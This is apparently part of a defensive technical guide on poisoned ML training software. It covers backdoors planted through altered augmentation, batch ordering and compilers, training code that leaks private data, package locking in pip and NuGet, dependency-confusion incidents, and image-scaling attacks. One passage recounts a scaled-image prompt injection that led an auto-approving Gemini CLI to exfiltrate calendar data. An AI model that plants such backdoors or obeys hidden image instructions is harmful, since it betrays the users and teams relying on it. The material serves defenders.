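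In the third version, every label stays correct and every image is one that the normal augmentation could have produced. The altered code trains a second model alongside the real one and uses it to search for augmentation settings that make a batch of clean images produce almost the same gradient as a batch with the trigger and false labels. After ten normal passes through CIFAR-10, Rance and colleagues needed only ten such batches of 128 images to make the trigger work 95.8% of the time, while normal accuracy fell from 83.8% to 79.1%. Inspecting the images would not reveal the attack, but the search takes noticeable time and a careful reader can find it in the source code.

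### Batch order and random numbers

The third version builds on *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), in which Shumailov and colleagues showed that changing the order of the training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, without adding or altering any examples. Training normally assumes that the code draws examples at random, but people rarely test this. The attacker's code tries many arrangements of the clean data and keeps the one whose gradient comes closest to that of a backdoored batch. The attack can also damage the model's general performance. Rance and colleagues report that their own result was 5.2% better than this method's best, so reordering alone was already fairly effective.

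A team can test for this by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, and logging each example's position in the dataset as training uses it. The team can then generate the order again on a clean machine with the same seed and software version. The two lists should match.

An attacker could also target the random number generator, which PyTorch uses to shuffle the data, choose augmentations and set the model's starting parameters. Gao and colleagues cite work by Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2024), who used the generator to attack randomised smoothing, a technique that adds random noise to inputs to make a model's answers more robust or to measure how robust they are. That attack is quite different from planting a backdoor. A generator that only produces numbers can't choose a harmful order because its output doesn't depend on the images. But an altered generator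 in a Python process could also read the images from memory, which would give it the information the reordering attack needs.

### Code that makes a model memorise private data

A model can also carry private information out of a training environment that has no network connection. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) introduced training code that does this. In the version for attackers who cannot access the model's parameters, the code generates extra training examples whose labels encode the pixels of a private image. The attacker later submits the same examples to the trained model and reconstructs the image from the labels it predicts. Encoding one CIFAR-10 image at reduced quality took 1,960 extra examples, so the attack could steal only about 25 to 50 images before accuracy suffered.

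*A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) describes an altered loss function that lets an attacker find out whether a particular example was in the training set. If the model was trained on hospital records, this can reveal that someone was a patient. The loss function creates an image of random noise from each training image, and the model memorises the noise image too. To check whether a photograph was used in training, the attacker recreates the matching noise image and submits it to the model.

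Across five datasets, the attacker identified over 99% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. For normally trained models, the average identification rate was 13% at the same error rate. Model accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average. Standard privacy audits showed nothing unusual because they use the original images, for which the model's outputs change little.

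The full attack adds layers to the model that anyone can see by comparing it with the published design. Chen and Pattabiraman added this second set of normalisation layers for the noise images, which upset batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the model using averages over each batch. When they changed only the loss, they identified about 52% of the training images, and accuracy suffered badly. A variant without the extra layers also worked, though less well, so a model that matches the published design may still have been attacked. Few people may check in any case. Chen and Pattabiraman cite a 2022 survey in which, on average, over 64% of participants admitted using outside code without inspecting it.

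An attacker with access to a model's parameters can recover whole training images. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* describes an attack on federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and send their updates to a central server. The attacker is the server, which also supplies the training code. The code alternates between the real task and a hidden one. For the hidden task, it treats every second parameter as part of another model, which learns to turn an index number into a stored image. Researchers recovered all 512 of the CIFAR-10 images they targeted, though the copies were near-perfect only up to about 128 images and visibly worse beyond that. The same code could work outside federated learning if a team published its model's parameters.

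### What changes in C#

Gao and colleagues encourage teams with security-critical applications to move to compiled languages, which have more security features, but they don't test any of these languages. The C# pipeline would get a limited benefit.

The C# compiler turns source code into an assembly, a file of intermediate code that the .NET runtime converts to machine code. The compiler checks that each value has the type the receiving method expects, and it ties each call to a named method in a named assembly. One package can't replace another package's method just by assigning to its name, as it can in Python. Ordinary code also can't change another class's private variables. The runtime normally loads an assembly only when the program first needs it, so a dependency the program never uses will usually not run during training.

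All assemblies in a .NET process run with the same permissions, so packages are not isolated from one another. A malicious assembly can change most private variables through reflection, a standard feature for inspecting and altering a running program. It can also use open-source libraries such as Harmony to replace other assemblies' methods in memory. These techniques are easier to spot than in Python, where a single assignment can replace another package's function. A machine-learning package has little reason to include a library for patching methods.

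Altering the assembly is simpler. If somebody replaces ML.NET's FastTree assembly with one whose methods have the same names and types, the team's program can run unchanged. The type checks still pass because they only confirm that a method returns a number, without testing whether the number is correct. The altered code could add invented sales records with a rare product code and a very high sales figure, and the decision trees could then grow a branch for that code. The experiments described above used Python, but code in any language can invent training examples. ML.NET also calls maths routines in native machine code, to which C#'s type checks don't apply. Intermediate code is easier to inspect than machine code because free tools can turn it back into fairly readable C#.

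### Signs of each alteration

Most of these alterations barely affect accuracy on ordinary test data, so a team has to look for signs of tampering in the software and the training run.

| Altered step | Effect on the model | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss calculation | Backdoor | Slower training and higher memory use than in earlier runs; extra passes through the model in the framework's record of its calculations |
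| PyTorch function overwritten by another package | Depends on the function; a replaced loss can plant a backdoor | A dependency that assigns to PyTorch's names or changes its callers' variables; PyTorch's own files look normal |
| Augmentation that changes labels | Backdoor triggered by, for example, a rotation | Labels differ before and after augmentation |
| Augmentation by a poisoned generator | Backdoor and a large loss of accuracy | Odd generated images; nothing suspicious in the code |
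| Augmentation with chosen settings | Backdoor and some loss of accuracy | A second model and a search procedure in the augmentation code; slower batches |
| Batch order | Backdoor or poorer performance | Order doesn't match the one that the seed should produce |
| Random number generator | Unreliable robustness estimates; possibly a route to altered batch order | Output differs from a clean copy's with the same seed |
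| Loss and model code that memorise noise images | Reveals which examples were in the training set | Extra normalisation layers in the main version; noise images in the loss calculation |
| Added training step that stores images | Attacker with the parameters can recover training images | A second update of the same parameters, with a loss unrelated to the task |
| C# assembly | Any change that the altered methods can make, including a backdoor | Digest differs from the official release; unexpected code after decompilation |

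## Verifying Python and C# code and packages before installation

Rejecting an altered file before installation is far easier than finding its effects in a trained model. For the image classifier and the C# pipeline, the team first pins its own code to an exact commit, then locks every package to an exact file and restricts where those files may come from.

### Fixing the repository to a commit

Git, the usual version-control system, stores each saved state of a repository as a commit and identifies it by a hash. To compute that hash, Git first hashes the contents of each file. For each folder, it then hashes a list of the names, permissions and hashes of everything inside. Finally, it hashes a short text that contains the hash of the top folder, the hash of the previous commit, the author, the dates and the message. A change to any file therefore changes the hashes of the folders above it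 and of the commit. The commit hash also covers the project's whole history, because each commit contains the hash of the one before.

Most Git repositories use SHA-1, which gives hashes of 40 hexadecimal digits. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, but an attacker would have to prepare both files in advance, and Git now checks for the known technique. Shortened hashes are a more practical danger. Git accepts abbreviations, often of seven digits, which have only 16<sup>7</sup>, or about 268 million, possible values. An attacker can generate commits until one matches the abbreviation, so the team should always record all 40 digits.

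The training server should fetch a fresh copy of that commit for each run, since someone may have edited the files in an existing folder. The hash doesn't cover uncommitted files, installed packages or anything the code downloads later.

A tag such as "v1.2" is much weaker than a commit hash. It is a readable name for a commit, and anyone with sufficient rights can point it at a different one. Container image tags have the same weakness. In March 2026, attackers exploited movable tags in an attack on Trivy, a tool that scans software and container images for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy through an add-on for GitHub Actions, the service that builds the image classifier's container.

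According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attackers moved 76 of the add-on's 77 version tags to malicious commits on 19 March. The public vulnerability record, reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, has the same figures. But one passage in Aqua's account mentions 75 tags, and Snyk counted 75 of 76.

For each tag, the attackers took the project's latest code and replaced one file, the script that starts the scan. They copied the author's name, dates and message from the tag's previous commit, so the history looked normal at a glance. The new script searched the build machine for passwords and access keys, sent them out and then ran the usual scan, so builds finished as expected. If the image classifier's team had scanned its image this way, the attackers could have obtained the key for uploading to the team's registry and used it to replace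 the training container.

A build that named the add-on by its full commit hash would have continued to run the old code. In the build instructions, such a reference looks like this:

`uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@57a97c7e7821a5776cebc9bb87c984fa69cba8f1`

GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags. Aqua Security suspects that the attackers moved the tags first and then published immutable releases, which locked in the malicious versions. The badge is therefore no substitute for the commit hash.

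The team should also check that the commit behind the hash belongs to one of the project's own branches or releases. GitHub stores a project together with its forks, which are other users' copies, and it can deliver a commit from a stranger's fork under the original project's name. The team also needs to check any separate program the add-on downloads, because the add-on's commit hash doesn't cover it. On the same day, the attackers released a malicious version of the Trivy program itself, 0.69.4.

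### Signed commits and a second reviewer

Anyone can put any name in a commit's author field, as the Trivy attackers did. A digital signature on the commit is better evidence of who made it. GitHub can verify signatures made with several kinds of key, and it automatically signs commits that people make through its website (GitHub's *Managing commit signature verification*). The forged Trivy commits lacked these signatures, which the genuine ones had. The forgeries also had dates as early as 2021 even though they followed a commit from March 2026, so those dates must be false.

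A missing signature is a useful warning only if something checks for it. GitHub's *About required commit signing* describes how repository administrators can protect a branch so that it accepts only commits with verified signatures. The Trivy attackers moved tags, so a rule for branches alone would not have stopped them. GitHub also lets administrators restrict who may create, move or delete tags, and the team should use both kinds of rule.

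Signatures don't help against a signer who is malicious or has lost control of an account. If an intruder logs in as a team member and edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub adds its valid signature to the change. Requiring approval from a second person makes this harder, because the attacker then needs two accounts or has to get the change past a reviewer. The rule should cancel an approval whenever someone adds another commit, or an attacker could get harmless code approved and then add malicious code. It should also apply to administrators and automated accounts. In the Trivy attack, the intruders used an automated account, aqua-bot, to publish the malicious program.

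Review covers only what goes through the repository, so it can't catch changes to installed files like those alleged in the ByteDance case.

### Locking Python packages

The image classifier's lock file must list PyTorch, OpenCV and all their dependencies, each with an exact version and a digest. Tools such as pip-tools and uv can generate this full list from one that names only PyTorch and OpenCV.

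pip enforces completeness once hash checking is on. If a single line in the file has a hash, pip requires one for every package, including dependencies that nobody listed, and stops if any is missing. It also requires exact versions. The reason for this strictness is that an attacker needs only one unchecked package. Since version 26.2, however, pip has had an option, `--no-require-hashes`, that limits checking to the packages with hashes. The team should search its build scripts for it.

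The rule has another gap. pip rejects MD5 and SHA-1 digests in the normal hash field because both are too weak, but for historical reasons it accepts an MD5 digest attached to a download address. The team should also search its requirements file for "#md5=" and replace any MD5 digests it finds with SHA-256 digests.

*Use “pip install” safely* recommends combining three options in one command:

```
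python -m pip install --require-hashes --no-deps \
  --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

`--require-hashes` makes pip fail, rather than skip checking, if someone has removed all the hashes from the file. `--no-deps` stops pip from installing anything that isn't in the file. `--only-binary :all:` restricts pip to wheels, the ready-built package format, so that pip doesn't run a package's own build code. If a package has no wheel, the team can build one on an isolated machine and lock its digest.

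A package version often has several wheels, for different operating systems and Python versions, and each wheel has its own digest. A requirements file can list all of these digests, and pip accepts any file that matches one.

Python also has a standard lock-file format, `pylock.toml`, which Cannon (2024) proposed in *PEP 751* to make installations reproducible. The Python community accepted it on 31 March 2025. Within weeks, pip added a command that writes these files, as Gooding (2025) reported in *Python Tools Are Quickly Adopting the New pylock.toml Standard*.

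A pylock.toml file records more than a requirements file does. The example in the Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* lists two wheels for NumPy 2.2.3, one for Windows and one for Linux, each with its address, upload time, size in bytes and SHA-256 digest. The installer must choose a wheel from this list without querying the index. It then checks the wheel's size and digest. The specification requires hashes for wheels, source archives and other archive files.

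For code installed from a Git repository, the format requires the commit hash. The file may also record the tag the developer requested, but installers must not use it to fetch the code. Entries that point to a local folder have no hash, so a team that uses the format should reject them, or build the folder into a wheel and lock that. The team should also change one digest in a test copy of the file and confirm that its installer refuses to continue, since support for the format differs between tools.

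### Locking NuGet packages

In a C# project file, a plain version number such as "4.0.0" means version 4.0.0 or later, and NuGet installs the lowest such version it can find. Microsoft's *PackageReference in project files* describes a project that specifies 4.0.0 when the server has only 4.1.0 and later, so NuGet installs 4.1.0. When somebody publishes 4.0.0 the next day, NuGet switches to it even though the project file hasn't changed.

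Setting the property `RestorePackagesWithLockFile` to true makes NuGet write `packages.lock.json`, which lists every direct and transitive package with a hash of its contents. When NuGet restores (downloads and prepares) the packages, it checks the packages it received against these hashes and stops if any don't match (Microsoft, *Enable repeatable package restores using a lock file*, 2018).

By default, NuGet rewrites the lock file whenever the dependencies in the project file change, so an edit to the project file could bring in a new package without anyone approving its hash. Locked mode makes the restore fail instead. Setting `RestoreLockedMode` in the project file is safer than typing `dotnet restore --locked-mode`, because .NET also restores packages automatically when somebody builds or runs the program. Developers can leave locked mode off on their own machines and commit the updated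 lock file for review.

If the sales-forecasting program uses a shared library from elsewhere in the company, NuGet uses only the program's own lock file when installing packages for the program. It ignores the library's lock file, even if that file lists a different version of the same package.

### Signatures and strong names in C#

NuGet packages can have two kinds of signature. An author signature shows that the package has not changed since its author signed it, wherever the copy came from. A repository signature shows that the package has not changed since the repository signed it. According to Microsoft's *Signed packages*, the public index nuget.org signs every package uploaded to it. It would therefore also sign a malicious package uploaded from a stolen account.

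When signature verification is on, NuGet blocks a package whose contents have changed since signing. But by default, it treats a package signed with an untrusted certificate as unsigned and installs it without a warning (Microsoft's *Manage package trust boundaries*). An attacker can exploit this by removing the signature or signing with their own certificate.

To prevent this, the team can set `signatureValidationMode` to "require" and list the certificates it trusts. For nuget.org packages, it can also list the accounts it trusts as owners. NuGet accepts a package if any one of its owners is trusted, so a less careful co-owner could still publish it. Microsoft documents the setting for Windows, so a team on Linux should confirm that NuGet rejects an unsigned package.

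| Check | What it establishes | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file in locked mode | The packages are those the team locked | Only if the team turns it on |
| Author signature | Nobody has changed the package since its author signed it | Only if the author signed, and with the same limits by system as below |
| Repository signature | Nobody has changed the package since the repository signed it | Always on Windows; by default on Linux since the .NET 8 SDK; off by default on macOS |
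| List of trusted signers | The package comes from an author, repository or owner the team chose | Only if the team sets it up |
| Strong name | Nothing useful for security | .NET 5 and later never check the signature |

Microsoft's *NuGet signed package verification* advises against enabling verification on macOS, so a developer's Mac may accept a package that a Linux server would reject.

Strong names give .NET assemblies a unique identity, so that older versions of .NET can distinguish between two libraries. Although they involve a key pair and a digital signature, Microsoft warns developers not to rely on them for security. It suggests that open-source developers consider putting the private key in their repository, where anybody can use it to sign an altered assembly with the same strong name.

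### Choosing where packages come from

A package's name identifies it only within one index. Companies often keep their own packages on a private index and take the rest from PyPI or nuget.org, so the same name can refer to different packages on the two indexes. In a dependency confusion attack, someone registers a private package's name on the public index, hoping that an installer will download the public package instead of the private one.

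pip is vulnerable if the team adds a private index with `--extra-index-url`. It doesn't prefer one index over another. It collects the candidates from all of them and normally takes the highest version, so an attacker only has to upload version 99.0 to PyPI. Another installer, uv, by default stops at the first index that has the name, which is safer if the private index comes first.

NuGet can also combine several sources. If two of them have the same package and version with different contents, the project may get either one, and without a lock file NuGet gives no warning. *Faster and Safer NuGet restore using Source Mapping and Lock files* recommends package source mapping alongside the lock file. The team lists name patterns for each source, for example that packages whose names begin with the company's name may come only from the private server. NuGet then ignores packages with those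 names on nuget.org. The mapping doesn't apply to packages already in the machine's shared package folder, because NuGet doesn't download them again, so the team should empty the folder when it introduces the mapping.

pip has no equivalent setting. For the image classifier, the simplest arrangement is one private index that contains every approved package, including copies of the public ones. The team gives pip this address with `--index-url`, which replaces PyPI, and blocks the servers from reaching PyPI directly.

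Many private index servers can pass requests for unknown packages on to the public index. This is convenient, but it can let in an attacker's public package that has the same name as one of the company's own. The server should never look up the company's package names in the public index, and for a training environment it is better to add each public package by hand. The mirror also needs protection, since whoever runs it can replace any file. The hashes in the lock file catch such a replacement if the team recorded them earlier and keeps them somewhere the mirror's administrators can't edit.

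### The torchtriton incident

PyTorch was the target of a dependency confusion attack in December 2022. The project publishes nightly builds, which are daily test versions, on its own index. On Linux, these builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on the same index. An outsider uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. The Sophos article *PyTorch machine learning toolkit pwned from Christmas to New Year* quotes PyTorch's explanation that pip installed the malicious package because PyPI took precedence over PyTorch's index.

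The package contained a program that collected user names, environment variables and the current folder's location. It could also read files in the user's home directory, including SSH keys, which give access to other servers (Bitdefender's *PyTorch identifies malicious dependency in its nightly build*). It sent the data out in encrypted DNS queries. DNS is the system that translates internet names into addresses, and many firewalls let its traffic through. The uploader later claimed that they had no malicious intent and had deleted the data, according to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022). None of the published accounts describes any change to the models people were training.

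In *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* (2022), the PyTorch Foundation told everyone who had installed the Linux nightly build with pip in those six days to remove it immediately. PyTorch then renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered that name on PyPI so nobody else could take it.

A lock file made before 25 December, with the genuine version and digest, would have blocked the malicious copy. But people who use nightly builds want the newest version, so they update their lock files often. Anyone who updated during those six days could have recorded the malicious package's digest, and pip would then have accepted the package on every server using that lock file.

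Restricting the package source would have worked in both situations. If pip had been able to get torchtriton only from PyTorch's own index or a private mirror of it, it would not have installed the file on PyPI. Reading the team's code would not have helped, because the name torchtriton was correct and the team had never requested the package directly.

### One package, altered after and before locking

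The two digests in the opening section illustrate what a lock file does and doesn't detect. Let "hello" stand for the genuine fsspec package in the image classifier's environment, and "Hello" for a copy with the same name and version that an attacker has altered.

| Step | Altered after locking | Altered before locking |
|---|---|---|
| File on the index when the team makes the lock file | Genuine (2cf24dba…) | Altered (185f8db3…) |
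| Digest in the lock file | 2cf24dba… | 185f8db3… |
| File on the index when the server installs | Altered (185f8db3…) | Altered (185f8db3…) |
| Result of the comparison | Different | Same |
| What pip does | Stops before installing anything | Installs the altered package |

The server receives the same altered file both times. Only the digest that the team recorded earlier is different.

PyPI makes the file swap in the middle column difficult because it doesn't accept a second file under a name it has already used, even if the publisher has deleted the original. An attacker would need access to PyPI's systems, to a private index that allows overwriting, or to the connection between the index and the server. The attack in the right-hand column only requires publishing a malicious release and waiting for teams to update, as happened with several packages in 2026.

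If the team's mirror still has a copy of the malicious file after it is removed from PyPI, the mirror will keep supplying it, and its digest will still match the lock file. The team has to delete the file from the mirror and replace the lock-file entry.

When a team first records a file's digest, it can't be sure the file is clean, but it can catch some attacks by downloading the file again through a different network or comparing the digest with one that someone recorded earlier and stored elsewhere. These checks reveal a mirror or connection that alters files for one victim, but not a file that was malicious when its publisher uploaded it. For that, the team needs other safeguards, such as an attestation linking the package to its source or a waiting period before it adopts the release.

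pip can make this mistake easy. If a developer runs it with `--require-hashes` on a file without hashes, it prints the digests of the packages it has just fetched, and pip's documentation suggests this as a convenient way to start the list. The printed digests describe whatever the index supplied at that moment, so copying them into the lock file without another check amounts to trusting the download.

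### When the lock file changes

An attacker who can change the training code in a repository can usually change the lock file in the same commit. The hashes will then match, because the attacker has supplied both the package and its hash. A routine update of PyTorch can change hundreds of lines in a lock file, and few reviewers will read them all.

An automated comparison of the old and new lock files can do most of this work. If a package keeps its version and file name but its digest changes, somebody has replaced the file and the update should stop. The comparison should also report new packages and any download addresses outside the approved index. A build machine that the author of the change doesn't control can then regenerate the lock file from the same requirements, and the team can investigate any differences. Repository rules can require a particular person to approve any change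 to the lock file.

People also weaken lock files by accident when they try to fix an error. If the contents of a NuGet package don't match the lock file, NuGet reports error NU1403. Microsoft's help page for the error first suggests updating the lock file to match the local package, if the developer believes that package is correct. It mentions tampering only at the end. The contributor guide for the password manager Bitwarden gives commands that empty the package folders, delete all the lock files and restore everything again.

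Regenerating the lock file often resolves a failed hash check because the usual cause is an outdated copy of the package on the developer's machine. But if an attacker has altered the package, regenerating the lock file records the attacker's hash as the correct one. On a training server, a failed hash check should stop the job. Before anyone changes the lock file, someone should keep the rejected package, find out where it came from and compare it with a fresh copy from the official index.

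### Code that runs during installation

When pip installs from a source archive, the package's build code can download more files, which the archive's hash doesn't cover. Pip also fetches the tools needed for the build, and the hashes in the requirements file don't cover those either. This is another reason to use `--only-binary :all:`.

Installing a wheel avoids the build step, but a wheel can still contain one of the start-up files described earlier, which run even if the training code never imports the package.

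NuGet packages can run code when somebody compiles a project that uses them. A package may include .props and .targets files, which contain build instructions that can start other programs, and compiler extensions called analyzers. NuGet uses both by default, and the build instructions can also apply to projects that depend on the package only indirectly. A malicious dependency of ML.NET could therefore run code on the machine that compiles the sales program, even though the program never calls it.

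The team can turn these parts off for an individual package by listing `build`, `buildTransitive` and `analyzers` under `ExcludeAssets` in the project file. Some packages need their build instructions, for example to copy native libraries into place, so the team has to test the result. Either way, the team should install and compile on a machine without cloud keys, publishing credentials or private data, and copy only the finished environment to the training server.

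### Code downloaded at run time

Even a complete lock file covers only what the installer fetches, and some training code downloads more code after it starts. The best-known example is Hugging Face's `trust_remote_code` option. The Python files that come with a model are not packages, so pip does not handle them. Unless the team specifies a version, the library takes the latest one from the main branch of the model's repository.

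The model's author, or anyone who steals the author's account, can therefore change the code that the image classifier's training run executes from one Monday to the next. The 2026 attack that made models memorise passwords used this kind of code.

Leaving the option off is the best protection, and most common model designs don't need it because their code is already part of transformers. If the team needs a model that requires it, the `revision` setting can pin the download to a full commit hash. This may not pin all the code, because a model's settings file can point the library to code in another repository, whose version is pinned separately with `code_revision`. It is safer to review the Python files once, copy them into the team's own model repository and load them from there, so that the repository's commit hash covers them too.

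PyTorch has a similar feature, `torch.hub`, which downloads and runs code from a GitHub repository. Model files can also contain code. Older PyTorch model files use Python's pickle format, which can run commands while the file is loading. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch by default loads only parameters and a few simple types from these files, but a script can turn this protection off. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only numbers and descriptive text.

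The team can search its own code for these options, but it can't easily search every dependency. A more dependable method is to cut the training server off from the internet, except for the team's own storage, once the environment is ready. Setting the environment variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` to 1 also makes Hugging Face's libraries use only local files. If a package then tries to fetch code during training, the download fails and the error shows the team what the lock file left out.

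## Checking binary libraries such as OpenCV

A lock file can ensure that the server installs the OpenCV package the team chose, but most of it is machine code that nobody on the team can read. The classifier depends on this code because it receives only the numbers OpenCV produces from the photographs. OpenCV decodes each JPEG file into a grid of pixels, shrinks the grid to 224 by 224, and reorders the colours, since it stores blue first and most models expect red first.

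Anyone who alters these functions controls every training image, whatever is on the disk. An altered decoder could draw a trigger on some of the grids it returns. It wouldn't receive the labels directly, but it could often infer them from the file path passed to OpenCV's reading function, because many image collections keep each class in a folder named after it. Compiled code can also search the rest of the process's memory for labels. A less obvious alteration changes only how OpenCV shrinks images.

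### Shrinking sixteen pixels to four

Take a greyscale image of 4 by 4 pixels, where 0 is black and 255 is white. The original is a plain light grey, with the value 200 everywhere. An attacker has changed two pixels to 0:

```
  0  200  200  200
200  200  200  200
200  200    0  200
200  200  200  200
```

To reduce this image to 2 by 2, a program can divide it into four blocks of four pixels and calculate one new pixel from each block. It can average the four pixels, or use only one, here the top-left, and ignore the other three.

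| Method | New top row | New bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 150, 200 | 200, 150 |
| Picking | 0, 200 | 200, 0 |

Picking produces a black and grey checkerboard, although 14 of the 16 original pixels are still grey. With averaging, each changed pixel counts for only a quarter of its block, so the pattern is faint. To produce the full checkerboard with averaging, the attacker would have to blacken two whole blocks, which anyone looking at the large image would see.

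Larger reductions make picking much riskier. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give an upper limit for the share *r* of pixels that can influence the result:

*r* ≤ (σ<sub>h</sub> × σ<sub>v</sub>) / (β<sub>h</sub> × β<sub>v</sub>)

Here β is how many times smaller the image becomes, horizontally and vertically, and σ is the width in pixels of the area that the program combines into each new pixel. In the small example, β is 2 and picking has a σ of 1, so the share is 1/4. A photograph of 1,792 by 1,792 pixels has to shrink eightfold to reach 224 by 224. With the widths that Quiring and colleagues found in the source code of three image libraries, the limits for that photograph are:

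| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (picking) | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Bilinear | 1/16 | 1/16 | All pixels |
| Bicubic | 1/4 | 1/4 | All pixels |
| Area (averaging) | All pixels | All pixels | All pixels |

Bilinear and bicubic resizing compute each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original image. OpenCV and TensorFlow average a fixed number of pixels regardless of the image's size, whereas Pillow, a common Python image library, averages over a larger area the more the image is shrunk.

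### Image-scaling attacks

Xiao and colleagues introduced attacks on this weakness in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). The attacker starts with an ordinary photograph S and a small target image T, and looks for the smallest change Δ that makes the photograph shrink to the target:

minimise ‖Δ‖<sup>2</sup>, subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε

The condition is that no pixel of the shrunken image may differ from the target by more than a small amount ε. The attacker has to know the resizing method and the final size, but doesn't need to know anything about the model or its training data. An insider would know the method and size, and an outsider can often guess them because the common libraries offer only a few methods.

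Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on 600 ImageNet photographs. The hidden image determined the model's answer almost every time, with the lowest rate, 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method. Hiding the change from people was harder. In a study, 36 participants missed most of the manipulated images if OpenCV or TensorFlow shrank them more than fivefold. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always spotted the hidden image, because the attacker had to change so many pixels.

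The attack can hide poisoned training data. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used it to conceal the trigger patch of a BadNets backdoor. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, hid a black square in some of them and used TensorFlow to shrink them back to 32 by 32 for training. With 5% of the training images changed, the backdoor worked almost perfectly, and hiding the square didn't reduce its success. They also hid a faint picture of a dog in photographs of cats, without changing any labels, so that the model would learn to classify that dog as a cat.

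Two automatic detectors available at the time missed the hidden squares because such a small change barely affects the statistics of a whole image. Detection has since improved. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports reliable detection when the attack changes the entire shrunken image, and strong results when it changes only a small part.

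Image-scaling attacks still work on current systems, although the recent evidence is about using models, not training them. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but show written instructions once a service has shrunk them. In one test, such an image led Google's Gemini command-line tool, configured to approve every action automatically, to send a user's calendar data to an attacker. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 58.75% on four commercial models after very heavy shrinking. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 by 128 pixels and 6.85% at 224 by 224.

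Averaging is a good but imperfect defence. Quiring and colleagues found that it leaves faint traces of the attack, which no longer produce the attacker's intended answer but can still cause a wrong one. They also developed a filter that rebuilds the vulnerable pixels from their neighbours before the image is shrunk, though this takes more computing time.

Trail of Bits recommends avoiding downscaling where possible. For the image classifier, the closest the team can come is to shrink all the photographs once by averaging, on a separate machine, and then inspect the small versions. If the team stores these in a lossless format and records their digests, the training run does not have to resize anything.

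### Switching the resizing method

An image classifier that resizes images with OpenCV's default method, bilinear interpolation, is vulnerable to downscaling attacks even if no software has been altered. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) lists both OpenCV and TensorFlow as susceptible by default, and warns that a malicious designer can make a safe procedure vulnerable as easily as a careful one can harden it. The team can make OpenCV use averaging instead by choosing `INTER_AREA`. An attacker who has hidden images in the training data then has to undo that choice unnoticed.

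Gao and colleagues sketch such a change for TorchVision, the image library that accompanies PyTorch. A malicious dependency reassigns the name for area resizing so that it refers to nearest neighbour. The training script still specifies area resizing, so a reviewer who reads it will see nothing wrong. But TorchVision now picks single pixels instead of averaging them, so an attack image that averaging would have made harmless works again.

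The published example doesn't exactly fit current TorchVision. Debian's copy of *functional.py* from TorchVision 0.21.0 lists seven resizing methods, including "box" but not "area", so the published line would only add an unused name. Python also prevents simple reassignment of an existing entry in this kind of list, but a malicious package could replace the whole resizing function.

It could also turn off antialiasing, the smoothing that makes TorchVision take all the pixels into account. According to PyTorch's *Resize*, antialiasing has been on by default since version 0.17. Code can turn it off for images that are PyTorch arrays, but bilinear and bicubic resizing of Pillow images always uses it.

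The same switch inside OpenCV's compiled code would be harder to find. The script, OpenCV's public source and the name `INTER_AREA` would all be correct, and only the machine code that implements `INTER_AREA` would differ. The model would probably still do well on ordinary photographs.

A small test image like the 4-by-4 grid can expose the switch, because an altered library would return 0 where averaging gives 150. Trail of Bits used checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges to work out which method each service used. A defender can use the same patterns to check what an installed library does.

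### Exploitable bugs in the genuine library

Even an unaltered copy of OpenCV can be dangerous if it has a bug that a malicious image can exploit. Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Summoning Demons*, looked for such bugs with fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of slightly changed inputs and records the crashes. To find wrong answers as well, they added code that made the program crash whenever it failed to find the face in a photograph, so the tool recorded those failures too.

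They found three bugs in OpenCV. Two corrupted memory. One of these could let an attacker run arbitrary code (CVE-2016-1516), and the other could crash the program (CVE-2016-1517). The third bug made OpenCV decode only part of certain valid JPEG files. After 10.1 million changes to a portrait, the tool produced a file that Google Photos displayed as a clear face but in which OpenCV detected no face.

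As a partial defence, Stevens and colleagues suggested first opening every image in another library and rejecting any that fail to open. Of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, seven passed this filter. (The paper gives the rate as 0.0022%, but seven out of 3,197 is 0.22%.) The images that exploited the decoding bug also passed, because they were correctly formatted.

These bugs are old, but similar ones still appear. In 2023, OpenCV's Python packages needed an urgent update because they contained a vulnerable copy of libwebp, a decoder for WebP images (CVE-2023-4863). In all these cases the attacker alters an image, not the library, so they are not software poisoning, and the library's digest and signature would still pass a check. But a team that trains on photographs from strangers should treat those images as a possible way into the training server, because an intruder can then alter any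 software there.

### Altered compilers

A compiler translates source code into machine code, so it can change a program even if nobody has tampered with the source code. Machine learning also has its own compilers, which translate a model into a faster program for a particular phone or processor. Gao and colleagues list these compilers among the parts of the supply chain that attackers can compromise, and cite *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024).

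In that attack, the altered compiler adds a backdoor while it translates a finished model. The training data, training code and saved parameters are all clean, so inspecting the original model doesn't reveal the backdoor. The compiled program contains extra instructions that detect the trigger and change the model's answer.

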